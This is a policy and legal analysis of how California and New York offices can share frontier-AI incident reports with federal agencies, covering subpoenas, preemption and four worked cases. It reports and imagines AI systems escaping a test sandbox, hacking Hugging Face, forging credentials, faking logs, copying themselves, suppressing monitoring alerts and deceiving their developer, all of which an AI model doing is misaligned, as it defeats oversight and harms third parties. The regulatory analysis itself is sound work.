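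The official should mark every page, the file name and any technical attachment as confidential, because a marking that appears only on a cover sheet will be lost when an analyst pastes two paragraphs into a new message. Cyber teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely a document may be shared. TLP:RED limits it to the individual recipients, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits it to their organization. The labels have no legal force, but most analysts at CISA will recognize them.

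The recipient's computer systems can expose even a well-marked report. For two months in 2023, a settings error on a DHS intelligence platform gave all its users access to documents meant for a restricted group. An internal inquiry found that people had opened 439 documents without authorization, according to Wired. The official should ask the recipient not to upload the report to a shared platform.

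The report needs a named recipient and a named backup, because a large agency can lose even a clear warning. In January 2018, a woman told the FBI's public tip line that Nikolas Cruz might carry out a school shooting. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami field office, and the next month Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI's internet complaint site would be an equally bad choice for a state report, since it received more than 850,000 complaints in 2024.

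Relying on a single personal contact is not much safer. Agents change jobs, go on leave and move to other work at short notice. Figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025 showed that nearly a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement. If the state's only contact is one of them, the report may sit unread while the state official assumes the FBI is investigating.

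The covering email should also ask the recipient to consult the state before passing the report to another agency or a company. Federal law may sometimes require the recipient to share it anyway, so the email should ask the recipient to tell the state afterwards if that happens. The email should name anyone else who already has a copy.

The official should not count the report as delivered until someone at the agency confirms reading it. If an intrusion is ongoing and no one has confirmed within an hour, the official should call the backup contact, then the agency's 24-hour operations center. For a less urgent report, these calls can wait until the next working day.

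Finally, the official should log the date and time of the transfer, the version sent, who approved it, the recipient, the undertaking and the acknowledgment. A colleague on the next shift can then see what remains to be done. The log should identify the report by a reference number and contain no details of the incident, because the public-records exemptions may not cover the log. The reasoning on the four risks belongs in a separate memo.

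An official who already has the contacts and a blank form should be able to finish all this within an hour. Each state office could test that by sending a practice message to the FBI and CISA and timing the replies.

### What the public knows about reports so far

The searches on 4 December 2026 found no public evidence that Cal OES had forwarded an incident report to a federal agency. This is weak evidence that it has not, since a confidential transfer would leave little public trace. Cal OES may also have had nothing to forward. The Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents, in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

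California has learned more from an investigation than from any incident report it has acknowledged. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The sharing clause does not cover the underlying documents because they are evidence rather than reports.

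Developers themselves have also begun reporting incidents to the federal government. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model assigned to practice on a copy of a government form. The copy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's live website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported this to the government.

In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for this. If that process works, a federal agency will often hear from the developer before a state. The state's copy would then be useful mainly as a check, because a developer might give the two governments different accounts. Cal OES and DFS should ask Michael's staff now whether the process will accept reports from states, and who will read them.

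### Whether the annual reports must reveal transfers

Cal OES's first annual report to the Legislature and the Governor is due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the report to include anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, but does not require Cal OES to explain what it did with the incident reports, including whether it transferred any. The State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official tracking page, showed no annual report filed by August 2026.

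The Attorney General's annual reports on covered employee reports, which ZwillGen describes, begin on the same date. SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to say in them how many reports the office sent to federal agencies.

Cal OES could still publish the number of reports it has sent to federal agencies. The number alone would rarely harm a developer's cybersecurity or reveal a trade secret. It might identify the developer in a year with only one incident, especially if journalists already knew about an FBI investigation. In that case, Cal OES could publish a range, or wait and publish a combined total for several years.

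If the first report shows no incidents, there may have been none that met SB 53's high threshold, or a developer may have failed to report one. Cal OES may still have sent reports to federal agencies, because it can also forward reports about events that turn out to fall below the threshold.

Legislators can ask Cal OES how many transfers it has made, and journalists can request a log of them. Both requests will work better if Cal OES has kept that log from the beginning. New York's first annual report is not due until 2028, so its office has time to decide what to count.

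## Federal subpoenas, preemption and a substitute federal reporting rule

A federal agency may ask for a report before the state office has decided to send it. The office can refuse an informal request, but it will usually have to obey a grand jury subpoena or a court order enforcing an agency's demand, even for documents its sharing clause does not cover.

### Informal requests

A letter or call from an FBI agent does not give a state office any new power or duty. Cal OES must still strongly consider the four risks before it sends an incident report, although the request is good evidence that someone needs the document. A request also does not let Cal OES send an internal-use summary, because the sharing clause does not cover those summaries.

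The office may also refuse. In *United States v. California* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California, the Ninth Circuit, declined to block a state law limiting what police could volunteer to immigration agents. The judges accepted that the law might frustrate federal enforcement but held that California had a right not to help. A refusal may only delay disclosure, though, since the agency can then subpoena the reports.

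### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that investigates crimes and decides whether to indict. In practice prosecutors issue its subpoenas, sometimes without the jurors' knowledge, as Mikos explains in *Can the States Keep Secrets from the Federal Government?* (2012). Grand juries have used subpoenas to get confidential tax returns, lawyers' disciplinary files and patients' complaints from state bodies that objected. In 1978 a federal appeals court rejected outright the Illinois Attorney General's argument that some state functions were immune from such subpoenas.

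Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, including state confidentiality law. SB 53's need-to-know rule would therefore not protect an internal-use summary from a federal grand jury. Calling the summary privileged would not help much either, because federal judges apply federal privilege law in federal criminal cases and have refused to recognize most privileges that states create.

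The office can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), if it argues that the documents are irrelevant, it must show no reasonable possibility that they would help the investigation. The office would have almost no chance of showing this for a report of the suspected crime itself, but it would have a better chance against a subpoena for every summary that every developer has ever filed.

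Federal secrecy rules bind prosecutors and grand jurors but generally not a subpoenaed witness, so the office may usually tell the developer about the subpoena. It should ask the prosecutor first, because the suspect may work for the developer.

### Administrative subpoenas

Many federal agencies can issue subpoenas without a grand jury. A U.S. Department of Justice study counted about 335 such powers. Only a court can enforce these subpoenas, but the judge will mainly consider whether the documents are relevant to a lawful investigation and whether the demand is too burdensome.

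The closest cases concern drug records. New Hampshire keeps a database of prescriptions, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) subpoenaed one person's records from its manager, Michelle Ricco Jonas. She refused, arguing in part that subpoenaing state officials invaded the state's sovereignty, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Jonas (1st Cir. January 2022)* (2022). A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Howard (2022), upheld an order requiring her to comply. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Prescription Warrantless Searches Get New Challenge* reports that the Ninth Circuit had already ruled for the DEA in a case over Oregon's database. The Oregon decision matters more to Cal OES because Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

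These cases rested on the DEA's own statute, so an official who receives a subpoena from another agency must check which law that agency is using. CISA, for example, could not use the subpoena power in the 2022 cyber incident reporting act against Cal OES, because that power excludes state government entities.

### Whether an FTC demand can reach a state office

In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC's main tool for such investigations is the civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents, answer questions or testify.

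The FTC can very probably serve a civil investigative demand on a state official. Section 57b-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets it serve one on any "person" who may have relevant material, even if it doesn't suspect that person of anything. The section defines "person" to include anyone "acting under color or authority of State law", which describes a Cal OES employee in charge of incident reports.

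The office could reply that courts ordinarily presume that "person" excludes a state, and that Congress added these words to reach officials whose own conduct was in question. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charles F. Monahan, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), a Supreme Court brief, describes such a case. The FTC had subpoenaed members of Massachusetts's pharmacy board because it suspected the board's own rules restrained competition, and the courts ordered them to testify. Those rulings do not settle whether the FTC can reach an office that merely stores another organization's report.

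Still, the wording favors the FTC. The agency's power depends on who has the documents, and the definition doesn't exclude state officials who aren't under investigation. The FTC could avoid most of the argument about whether a state is a "person" by naming an individual official.

The official could petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand within 20 days of receiving it, or by its due date if that came sooner. A petition would pause the deadline for complying only for the disputed parts. If the official then refused to comply, the FTC would have to seek an order from a federal district court.

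The demand must also concern unfair or deceptive practices or an antitrust violation. A report that OpenAI's safeguards had failed could be relevant if the company had advertised those safeguards, but a report that someone stole a developer's model weights might not be.

For a state that wants to cooperate, a formal demand has the advantage of protecting the report more firmly than Exemption 4 protects an ordinary transfer. Section 57b-2 of the same title exempts from FOIA material that the FTC obtains by compulsion in a law enforcement investigation, or that someone provides voluntarily in place of a demand. However, the FTC may not need the state, since it can demand the developer's own copy along with the logs and emails that are not in the report.

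### Responding to a demand

The office should send any subpoena or demand to its lawyers the day it arrives and preserve every document the demand covers. It should then produce only what the demand describes.

A state that is compelled to send a report still has good reason, because of the four risks, to ask for a secure channel or a narrower request. In California, complying should not open the report to the public, because the waiver rule exempts disclosures required by law.

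| Federal request | Must the office comply? | Can it reach California's internal-use summaries? | How the office can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | No | No | Decline, or ask the agency to contact the developer |
| Grand jury subpoena | Yes, unless a judge cancels or narrows it | Yes | Ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Very probably, if a court enforces it | Very probably, if they are relevant | Petition the FTC, then oppose enforcement in court |
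| Another agency's subpoena | It depends on that agency's statute | It depends on the same statute | Oppose enforcement in court |

Cal OES should therefore never promise a developer that federal investigators will not see a summary. It can promise not to volunteer one.

### Whether Congress could order states to forward reports

Congress might prefer to require state offices to forward every incident report, but the anti-commandeering rule stops the federal government from forcing state governments to run federal programs.

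In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the part of the Brady Act that required local law enforcement chiefs to check whether people could lawfully buy handguns. The majority held that Congress may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory program. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court extended the rule to a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, holding that Congress may not forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it may not order it to pass one.

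*Printz* left open whether Congress can pass laws that only require states to provide information. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion did not address such laws because none was before the Court. Justice O'Connor, concurring, likewise noted that the Court had not decided whether "purely ministerial reporting requirements" are constitutional.

Lower courts have mostly filled this gap by ruling for the federal government. For example, they upheld a requirement that state medical boards pass hospitals' disciplinary decisions to a national database. They reasoned that a state spends little to send information it already has, and that supplying information is different from running a federal program. That reasoning would apply well to forwarding a four-item incident report.

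Mikos argues that the distinction is unsound. Much of law enforcement consists of gathering information, and the Brady Act required little more than a database search. He also argues that the main harm comes later, when people stop confiding in a state that must pass on what they say. This objection is strong for incident reports, because developers can lawfully keep them very short.

Court rulings since he wrote have been mixed. After *Murphy*, several federal trial judges struck down a statute that barred cities from restricting what their employees told immigration agents. But in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that state courts send the federal government copies of certain adoption decrees. State judges have a special constitutional duty to apply federal law, so *Brackeen* does not settle what Congress may require of an executive office like Cal OES.

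A federal law that only required states to forward copies of incident reports would probably survive an anti-commandeering challenge (perhaps a two-in-three chance). One that required Cal OES to investigate incidents or question developers for the FBI would very probably fail. It would be much safer for Congress to make developers report directly to a federal agency, because the anti-commandeering rule protects states, not companies.

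### Evidence the California Attorney General obtains by subpoena

The sharing clause does not cover documents that the Attorney General gets by investigating a developer. CBS News reported that the subpoena to OpenAI was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. OpenAI's response could therefore contain far more than an incident report would.

Sections 11180 to 11183 of the Government Code, the usual basis for such subpoenas, have their own rules on sharing. The first three let the head of a state department investigate, issue subpoenas and delegate those powers. Section 11183 forbids officers to reveal what they learn about a company's private business from subpoenaed documents, except in listed circumstances. An officer who breaks this rule commits a misdemeanor and can no longer act for the department.

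One exception, in section 11181(g), allows the Attorney General to give evidence to a federal prosecutor responsible for investigating the unlawful activity, or to an agency that enforces related laws. The recipient must agree to keep the material as confidential as the state's rules require. The FBI and the FTC could both qualify. CISA is less likely to qualify because it does not enforce laws against companies. However, section 11180.5 lets the Attorney General ask a federal agency to assist with an investigation and share documents with it if it makes the same confidentiality promise.

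The law therefore requires a promise of confidentiality before the state shares subpoenaed evidence, while for an incident report the promise is only a sensible precaution. Both sets of rules can apply to copies of the same document. If OpenAI filed an incident report with Cal OES and later produced a copy in response to the subpoena, the state should send the FBI the Cal OES copy under the sharing clause.

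Any official can, however, send the FBI anything the Attorney General has put in a public court filing, such as the complaint against OpenAI.

### A federal reporting rule in place of the state's

Both statutes allow the state office to accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own. The office would first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to require reports to the state.

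A developer that wanted to use the substitute would declare this to the office. From then on, breaking the federal standard would also violate state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, for example because an agency weakens it.

The New York State Senate bill requires a developer using the federal route to send the New York office a copy of its report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. California's section has no such requirement, so a developer could satisfy SB 53 by reporting only to a federal agency, and Cal OES would have nothing to review, forward or count in its annual report. California could also find it hard to enforce a federal reporting duty without seeing the reports.

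Cal OES can avoid this because designation is optional. Before designating a rule, it could get the federal agency to agree in writing to send Cal OES a copy of every report. The New York office could probably also pass its copies to Cal OES. Both states would still receive internal-use summaries, since the substitute replaces only incident reporting.

There was no public sign by early December 2026 that Cal OES had designated a federal rule, and New York's power to do so begins on 1 January 2027. Neither office has an obvious rule to designate. CISA's pending rule under the 2022 act would apply only to cyber incidents, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October could count as a guidance document, but only if their reporting standards are as demanding as the state's.

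### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

Federal law can displace, or preempt, a state law on the same subject. Congress declined to preempt state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration has since tried to get those laws preempted.

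Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order cannot itself cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to override a state statute.

On 1 July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement would be a weak basis for challenging incident reporting requirements in any case, because a developer can report an incident to a state without misleading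 consumers.

Courts have not tested these theories. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects two constitutional arguments against the RAISE Act. One is that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states.

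The other argument is that the act compels speech. Developers could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. That law required companies to give opinions on disputed subjects, while an incident report gives the facts of a dangerous event and stays confidential. The speech argument is therefore stronger against the published safety frameworks than against incident reports.

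The administration has had more success with political pressure. A Utah bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and that it died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session.

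### The bills in Congress

Only a federal statute could displace both state laws cleanly, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. A House draft that circulated in June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also have extended the 2015 sharing act through fiscal 2035, preserving a federal protection for sharing technical details while putting at risk the state laws that require the reports.

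The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is aimed more directly at those laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. California could argue that its duties are not "new" because they already apply. Developers would answer that "new" covers any obligation beyond what federal law requires.

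Trahan, a Democrat, has since proposed a different approach in an outline of 19 November, which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte, a Republican, has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats won both chambers in November, so her version has better prospects in the Congress that meets in January. Any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

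Even under this version, California's reporting deadline might be preempted. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report, SB 53's 15-day deadline would look less protective, while New York's 72-hour deadline would match the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear who would compare the state and federal laws, or whether they would compare whole statutes or single provisions.

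### Reports a state already holds

If Congress or a court ended only the duty to report, the power to share reports would probably survive, because it imposes nothing on developers and only governs what a state office may do with documents it has. Cal OES could still send the FBI an old incident report, along with new ones from the public or from developers that chose to file.

A court that strikes down part of these laws can usually leave the rest in force. The New York bill expressly provides for this, and section 24 of California's Business and Professions Code does the same for the whole code.

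The position would be much worse if a whole statute were invalidated. The office would lose both its sharing clause and its public-records exemption. If a journalist then requested reports that developers had filed in confidence, the office would have to rely on general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, to withhold them. Cal-CSIC's own statute would still cover cyber threats, but not a report about a biological weapon.

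Developers would probably ask the court to order their reports returned or sealed. The office should preserve the reports until a judge decides, since destroying them could break records laws and deprive investigators of evidence. A federal grand jury could still subpoena any reports the state kept.

Federal agencies would still have any copies they received before a ruling. If a court will soon decide whether to void the whole statute, the office should review its pending reports and promptly decide which ones a federal agency needs, weighing the risks as carefully as usual.

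## Four reports worked through from receipt to transfer

The first case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is real. The other three are invented and set in 2027, but they apply the law as it stood in early December 2026. If California widens its definition of a critical safety incident before the 2027 dates, more of these events will be reportable.

### A real case: the attack on Hugging Face

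In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test computers had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the models exploited a flaw in that server to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, found some of its users' credentials exposed online, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

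Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of it.

The table tests these facts against the four kinds of critical safety incident.

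| Kind of incident | What happened | Definition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | The published accounts describe no theft of a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the harm was far below the required scale | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but nobody was hurt | No |
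| Deception of the developer | The models faked records and forged credentials, but it is debatable whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind applies only to frontier models. OpenAI says the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both are very probably frontier models.

There is good evidence of deception. Mission Local reported faked activity logs, and OpenAI's own account gives two more examples. Agents forged an administrator's credential, which the package server accepted. They also stored their own file on that server under a trusted file's name, so that OpenAI's systems might run it. Most of a developer's controls are software, so it would be a weak reply for OpenAI to say that these tricks fooled software and not the company.

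The exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" gives OpenAI a somewhat better argument. OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July statement that the test prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Forging a credential is a common method of exploitation, so OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to elicit it. But OpenAI designed the test to elicit attacks on the test's targets, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

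That leaves the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk. In its report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which suggests a new danger. But the models were looking for test answers and did limited damage. The question is close, and no court has ruled on it. Cal OES's view that the hack fell below the threshold is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident and defensible for the fourth, so a report was probably not required.

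If the report was compulsory, its deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, the 15 days ended on 4 August. A strict reader could count from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken over the package server with administrator-level access. They already knew that agents in the test had been using the server to pass messages. A report would then have been due on 20 July, but it would have covered the takeover of OpenAI's server, not the later attack on Hugging Face.

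Nobody has said publicly that OpenAI or Hugging Face filed a report with Cal OES. The state's testimony on 10 August does not settle whether one was filed, because OpenAI could have reported an event below the threshold as a precaution.

Federal agencies learned of the attack anyway. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had told law enforcement agencies, which it did not name (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). OpenAI promised to share its technical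 report with "relevant government authorities" (The Next Web, *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*).

### What Cal OES could have sent in July

If OpenAI had filed a precautionary report on 21 July with technical details attached, the sharing clause would very probably have covered it, even though the hack fell below the threshold.

The main risk to weigh would have been to the developer's cybersecurity. OpenAI was still working with Artifactory's maker, JFrog, to repair the flaw, and other companies used the same product. A leaked attachment could have helped someone attack them. That was a reason to send the details to few people, but also to send them quickly, because those companies could not defend themselves against a flaw they did not know about.

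CISA would have been the best first recipient, with the FBI second until it had ruled out a human offender. Five days earlier, the FBI would have come first, because Hugging Face did not yet know whether a person was directing the attack. CISA could also have helped warn the other online services whose accounts the models had used, but it would have needed to check with OpenAI first, because OpenAI was already notifying them.

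Cal OES should have put the technical details in a separate attachment and claimed protection for them under the 2015 sharing act, which was in force. PCII status would have been harder to get for an account of the attack on Hugging Face than for the Artifactory flaw, if hospitals or power companies used Artifactory. Protection for the explanation of why the models behaved as they did would have depended on the FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information, so Cal OES should have asked CISA for the confidentiality undertaking.

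An official could have called CISA's state coordinator, confirmed the recipient and sent the encrypted file that afternoon. No statute set a deadline for sending it, so the official had time to ask OpenAI first which agencies already had the details.

### What California's lawsuit adds

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim that OpenAI failed to file an incident report. This may mean that the Attorney General also doubts one was due, but he could have had other reasons to omit the claim.

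Some of the allegations bear on the fourth kind of incident. The complaint, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The state also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts. Those agents were doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply to them. However, a report would be due only if an agent suppressed an alert to deceive the developer, not if it was merely able to suppress one.

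According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but admitted to more than 80. OpenAI would have had to report an incident to Cal OES only if it met one of the four definitions, so the larger number does not show that it owed 80 reports. A model can escape a test environment without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer.

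No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It also denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of the attack. Federal agencies could read anything in the public court file.

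### An invented case: a model deceives its developer

An AI company in San Francisco uses an unreleased frontier model to manage its computing jobs. Staff in its New York office use the same model. On Monday, 4 January 2027, an engineer notices that the records of some jobs do not match the electricity the computers used. By 10 a.m. the company has confirmed that the model started extra copies of itself and rewrote the records to hide them from the monitoring software. Nobody is hurt, and the copies did not reach any outside system.

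This is very probably a critical safety incident of the fourth kind. The model deceived its developer during ordinary work to get around monitoring. It also showed that it could evade its developer's control, one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that a few extra copies did not materially increase that risk, but relying on that argument would be unwise given the penalties for failing to report.

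New York's 72-hour deadline runs from confirmation, so the developer must report by 10 a.m. on Thursday, 7 January. California counts in days and excludes the first day, so the report to Cal OES is due on Tuesday, 19 January.

| Date in January 2027 | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 | The developer confirms the incident and the 72 hours begin | The developer has discovered the incident |
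| Thursday 7 | The report is due by 10 a.m., and the office can send it to a federal agency the same day | The developer need not have filed anything |
| Tuesday 19 | The office has had the report for 12 days | The report is due |

The New York deadline could fall even earlier. If the engineer had seen enough on Saturday, 2 January, to form a reasonable belief that the model was deceiving the company, the report would be due on Tuesday, 5 January. The 24-hour duty does not apply in either state, because nothing suggests an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

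On 7 January the New York office receives a report with the four required items. An official calls the company's registered contact, who says the company has suspended the model and has not told any federal agency. The official asks for an amended report explaining how the model changed the records. The company agrees, although it does not have to provide one.

The RAISE Act's sharing clause very probably lets the office send both versions to a federal agency. The official writes a short memo on the clause's five factors. The incident is serious although it hurt nobody, the suspension has reduced the continuing risk, and no federal agency has the information from another source. The memo also covers trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity, because the amended report describes the company's monitoring methods and a leak could help a rival or an attacker.

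CAISI is the right recipient, since there is no outside victim and no sign of a crime. That would change if the company found that an employee had told the model to hide the jobs.

PCII status probably does not cover this report, because the deception did not threaten critical infrastructure. The office can use the 2015 sharing act only if Congress has renewed it. The office should therefore get CAISI's written promise of confidentiality, mark the description of the monitoring methods as commercial information, and name the company's contact for any FOIA request. It should leave analysis out of the email, because New York's records law may not protect it.

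The official calls the standards institute that houses CAISI, gets the names of a recipient and a backup, and sends the encrypted report once the undertaking arrives. Because the model is suspended, the office can wait a day for the undertaking. If the copies were still running and the company could not stop them, the office should send the report without waiting.

CAISSI can therefore have the report on 7 or 8 January, while Cal OES may have nothing until 19 January. The New York office could tell Cal OES about the incident sooner, but it should do this by telephone, because California's exemption protects reports submitted under SB 53 and may not cover a copy from another state's agency. When Cal OES receives the developer's own report, it should ask CAISSI what it already has. Sending the California report too is worthwhile if the two differ.

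If the developer also has to report in Illinois and threatens to challenge New York's transfer, Illinois officials could send their copy the same day.

### An invented case: the concern appears only in a summary

Suppose instead that the same company never finds false records in its ordinary work. Its researchers test whether the model will tamper with its own monitoring, and the model does in 3 of 200 trials. The company concludes that internal use of the model carries a higher catastrophic risk than it had thought.

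No incident report is due, because the exclusion covers a test designed to elicit this deception. The company reports the finding to the states only in its internal-use summary. New York's summary is normally due by 30 April, but California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, according to the provision quoted on the Cal OES website. The two offices could therefore receive the same finding weeks apart.

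New York's sharing clause expressly covers the summary. Because there is no incident to assess, the official's memo should consider how bad the consequences would be if the model behaved this way in ordinary use. Trade secrets matter more than in the previous case because the summary describes what an unreleased model can do and probably how the company tests it.

CAISI is again the best recipient. The office should first ask the company to send CAISI the summary directly. The company could then add the test results, negotiate its own promise of confidentiality and avoid the doubts about New York's exemption for summaries. If the company refuses, the office can still send its copy.

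If it refuses, the official removes the planned release date and anything else CAISI doesn't need to understand the test, and addresses the email to the two or three CAISI analysts the office has authorized to read the document. The office gets the confidentiality undertaking before sending anything, because FOIA's exemption for commercial information will be the summary's main protection once a federal agency holds it. The transfer has no statutory deadline and there is no emergency, so spending several days on these steps does no harm.

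Cal OES may hold an identical summary, but neither its sharing clause nor Cal-CSIC's power over cyber threats covers it. Cal OES should ask the company to contact CAISI. If the company refuses, Cal OES should keep the summary unless a federal grand jury or another authority with the necessary power demands it.

The same concern could reach Cal OES in two kinds of document that it is allowed to forward. One is a report from a covered employee, although the Attorney General is more likely to receive it. The other is an incident report from the company, if the model behaves the same way outside a test. An official who reads a summary should therefore check whether the behavior it describes happened during ordinary work. If it did, the official should ask the company why it has not filed an incident report.

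California's stricter rule gives this company little practical protection, because New York's office can send its own copy of the summary regardless of California's clause. The rule matters more to a developer whose models have no connection to New York, though such developers would be rare among the largest companies.

### An invented case: stolen weights and a hospital

In February 2027, someone steals the weights of a frontier model from its developer in California. The developer discovers the theft but knows of no injury, so neither state requires a report. On Monday, 8 March, an attacker uses the stolen model to break into a hospital network in Sacramento. The model finds a flaw in the software of the hospital's infusion pumps and changes the doses. Six patients are seriously injured.

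On Tuesday, 9 March, the hospital's investigators find part of the attacker's system and call the developer. At 2 p.m. the developer confirms that the model is the stolen one. The attacker still has access to the pumps.

The theft now fits the first definition because it has resulted in bodily injury. The developer might argue that the attacker, not the theft, caused the injuries. But copying a file does not injure anyone by itself, so if a later criminal act broke the causal connection, the definition would cover almost no thefts. The second definition does not apply because six injuries are far fewer than it requires.

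The developer also cannot rely on the exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software, even though the attacker used ordinary hacking tools as well. That exclusion applies when the model did not materially contribute to the harm, as Mayer Brown (2025) notes. But it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and the first kind of incident does not depend on that definition.

More patients could be hurt at any moment, so the developer must tell an appropriate authority by 2 p.m. on Wednesday, 10 March. It meets that duty by calling the FBI at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. If the model has a connection to New York, the developer must also report to the office there by 2 p.m. on Friday, 12 March. It must report to Cal OES by Wednesday, 24 March, on the better reading of SB 53.

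This developer files with Cal OES without waiting, at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, and attaches a technical account. If it had not filed, the hospital could have filed a report itself.

The sharing clause plainly covers the developer's report. An official at Cal OES writes a paragraph on each of the four risks:

- **Trade secrets:** the attachment describes how the developer stores its models, which only the FBI needs to know.
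- **Public safety:** the attacker could change more doses, and other hospitals may use the same pumps.
- **The developer's cybersecurity:** the thief's way into the developer's network may still be open.
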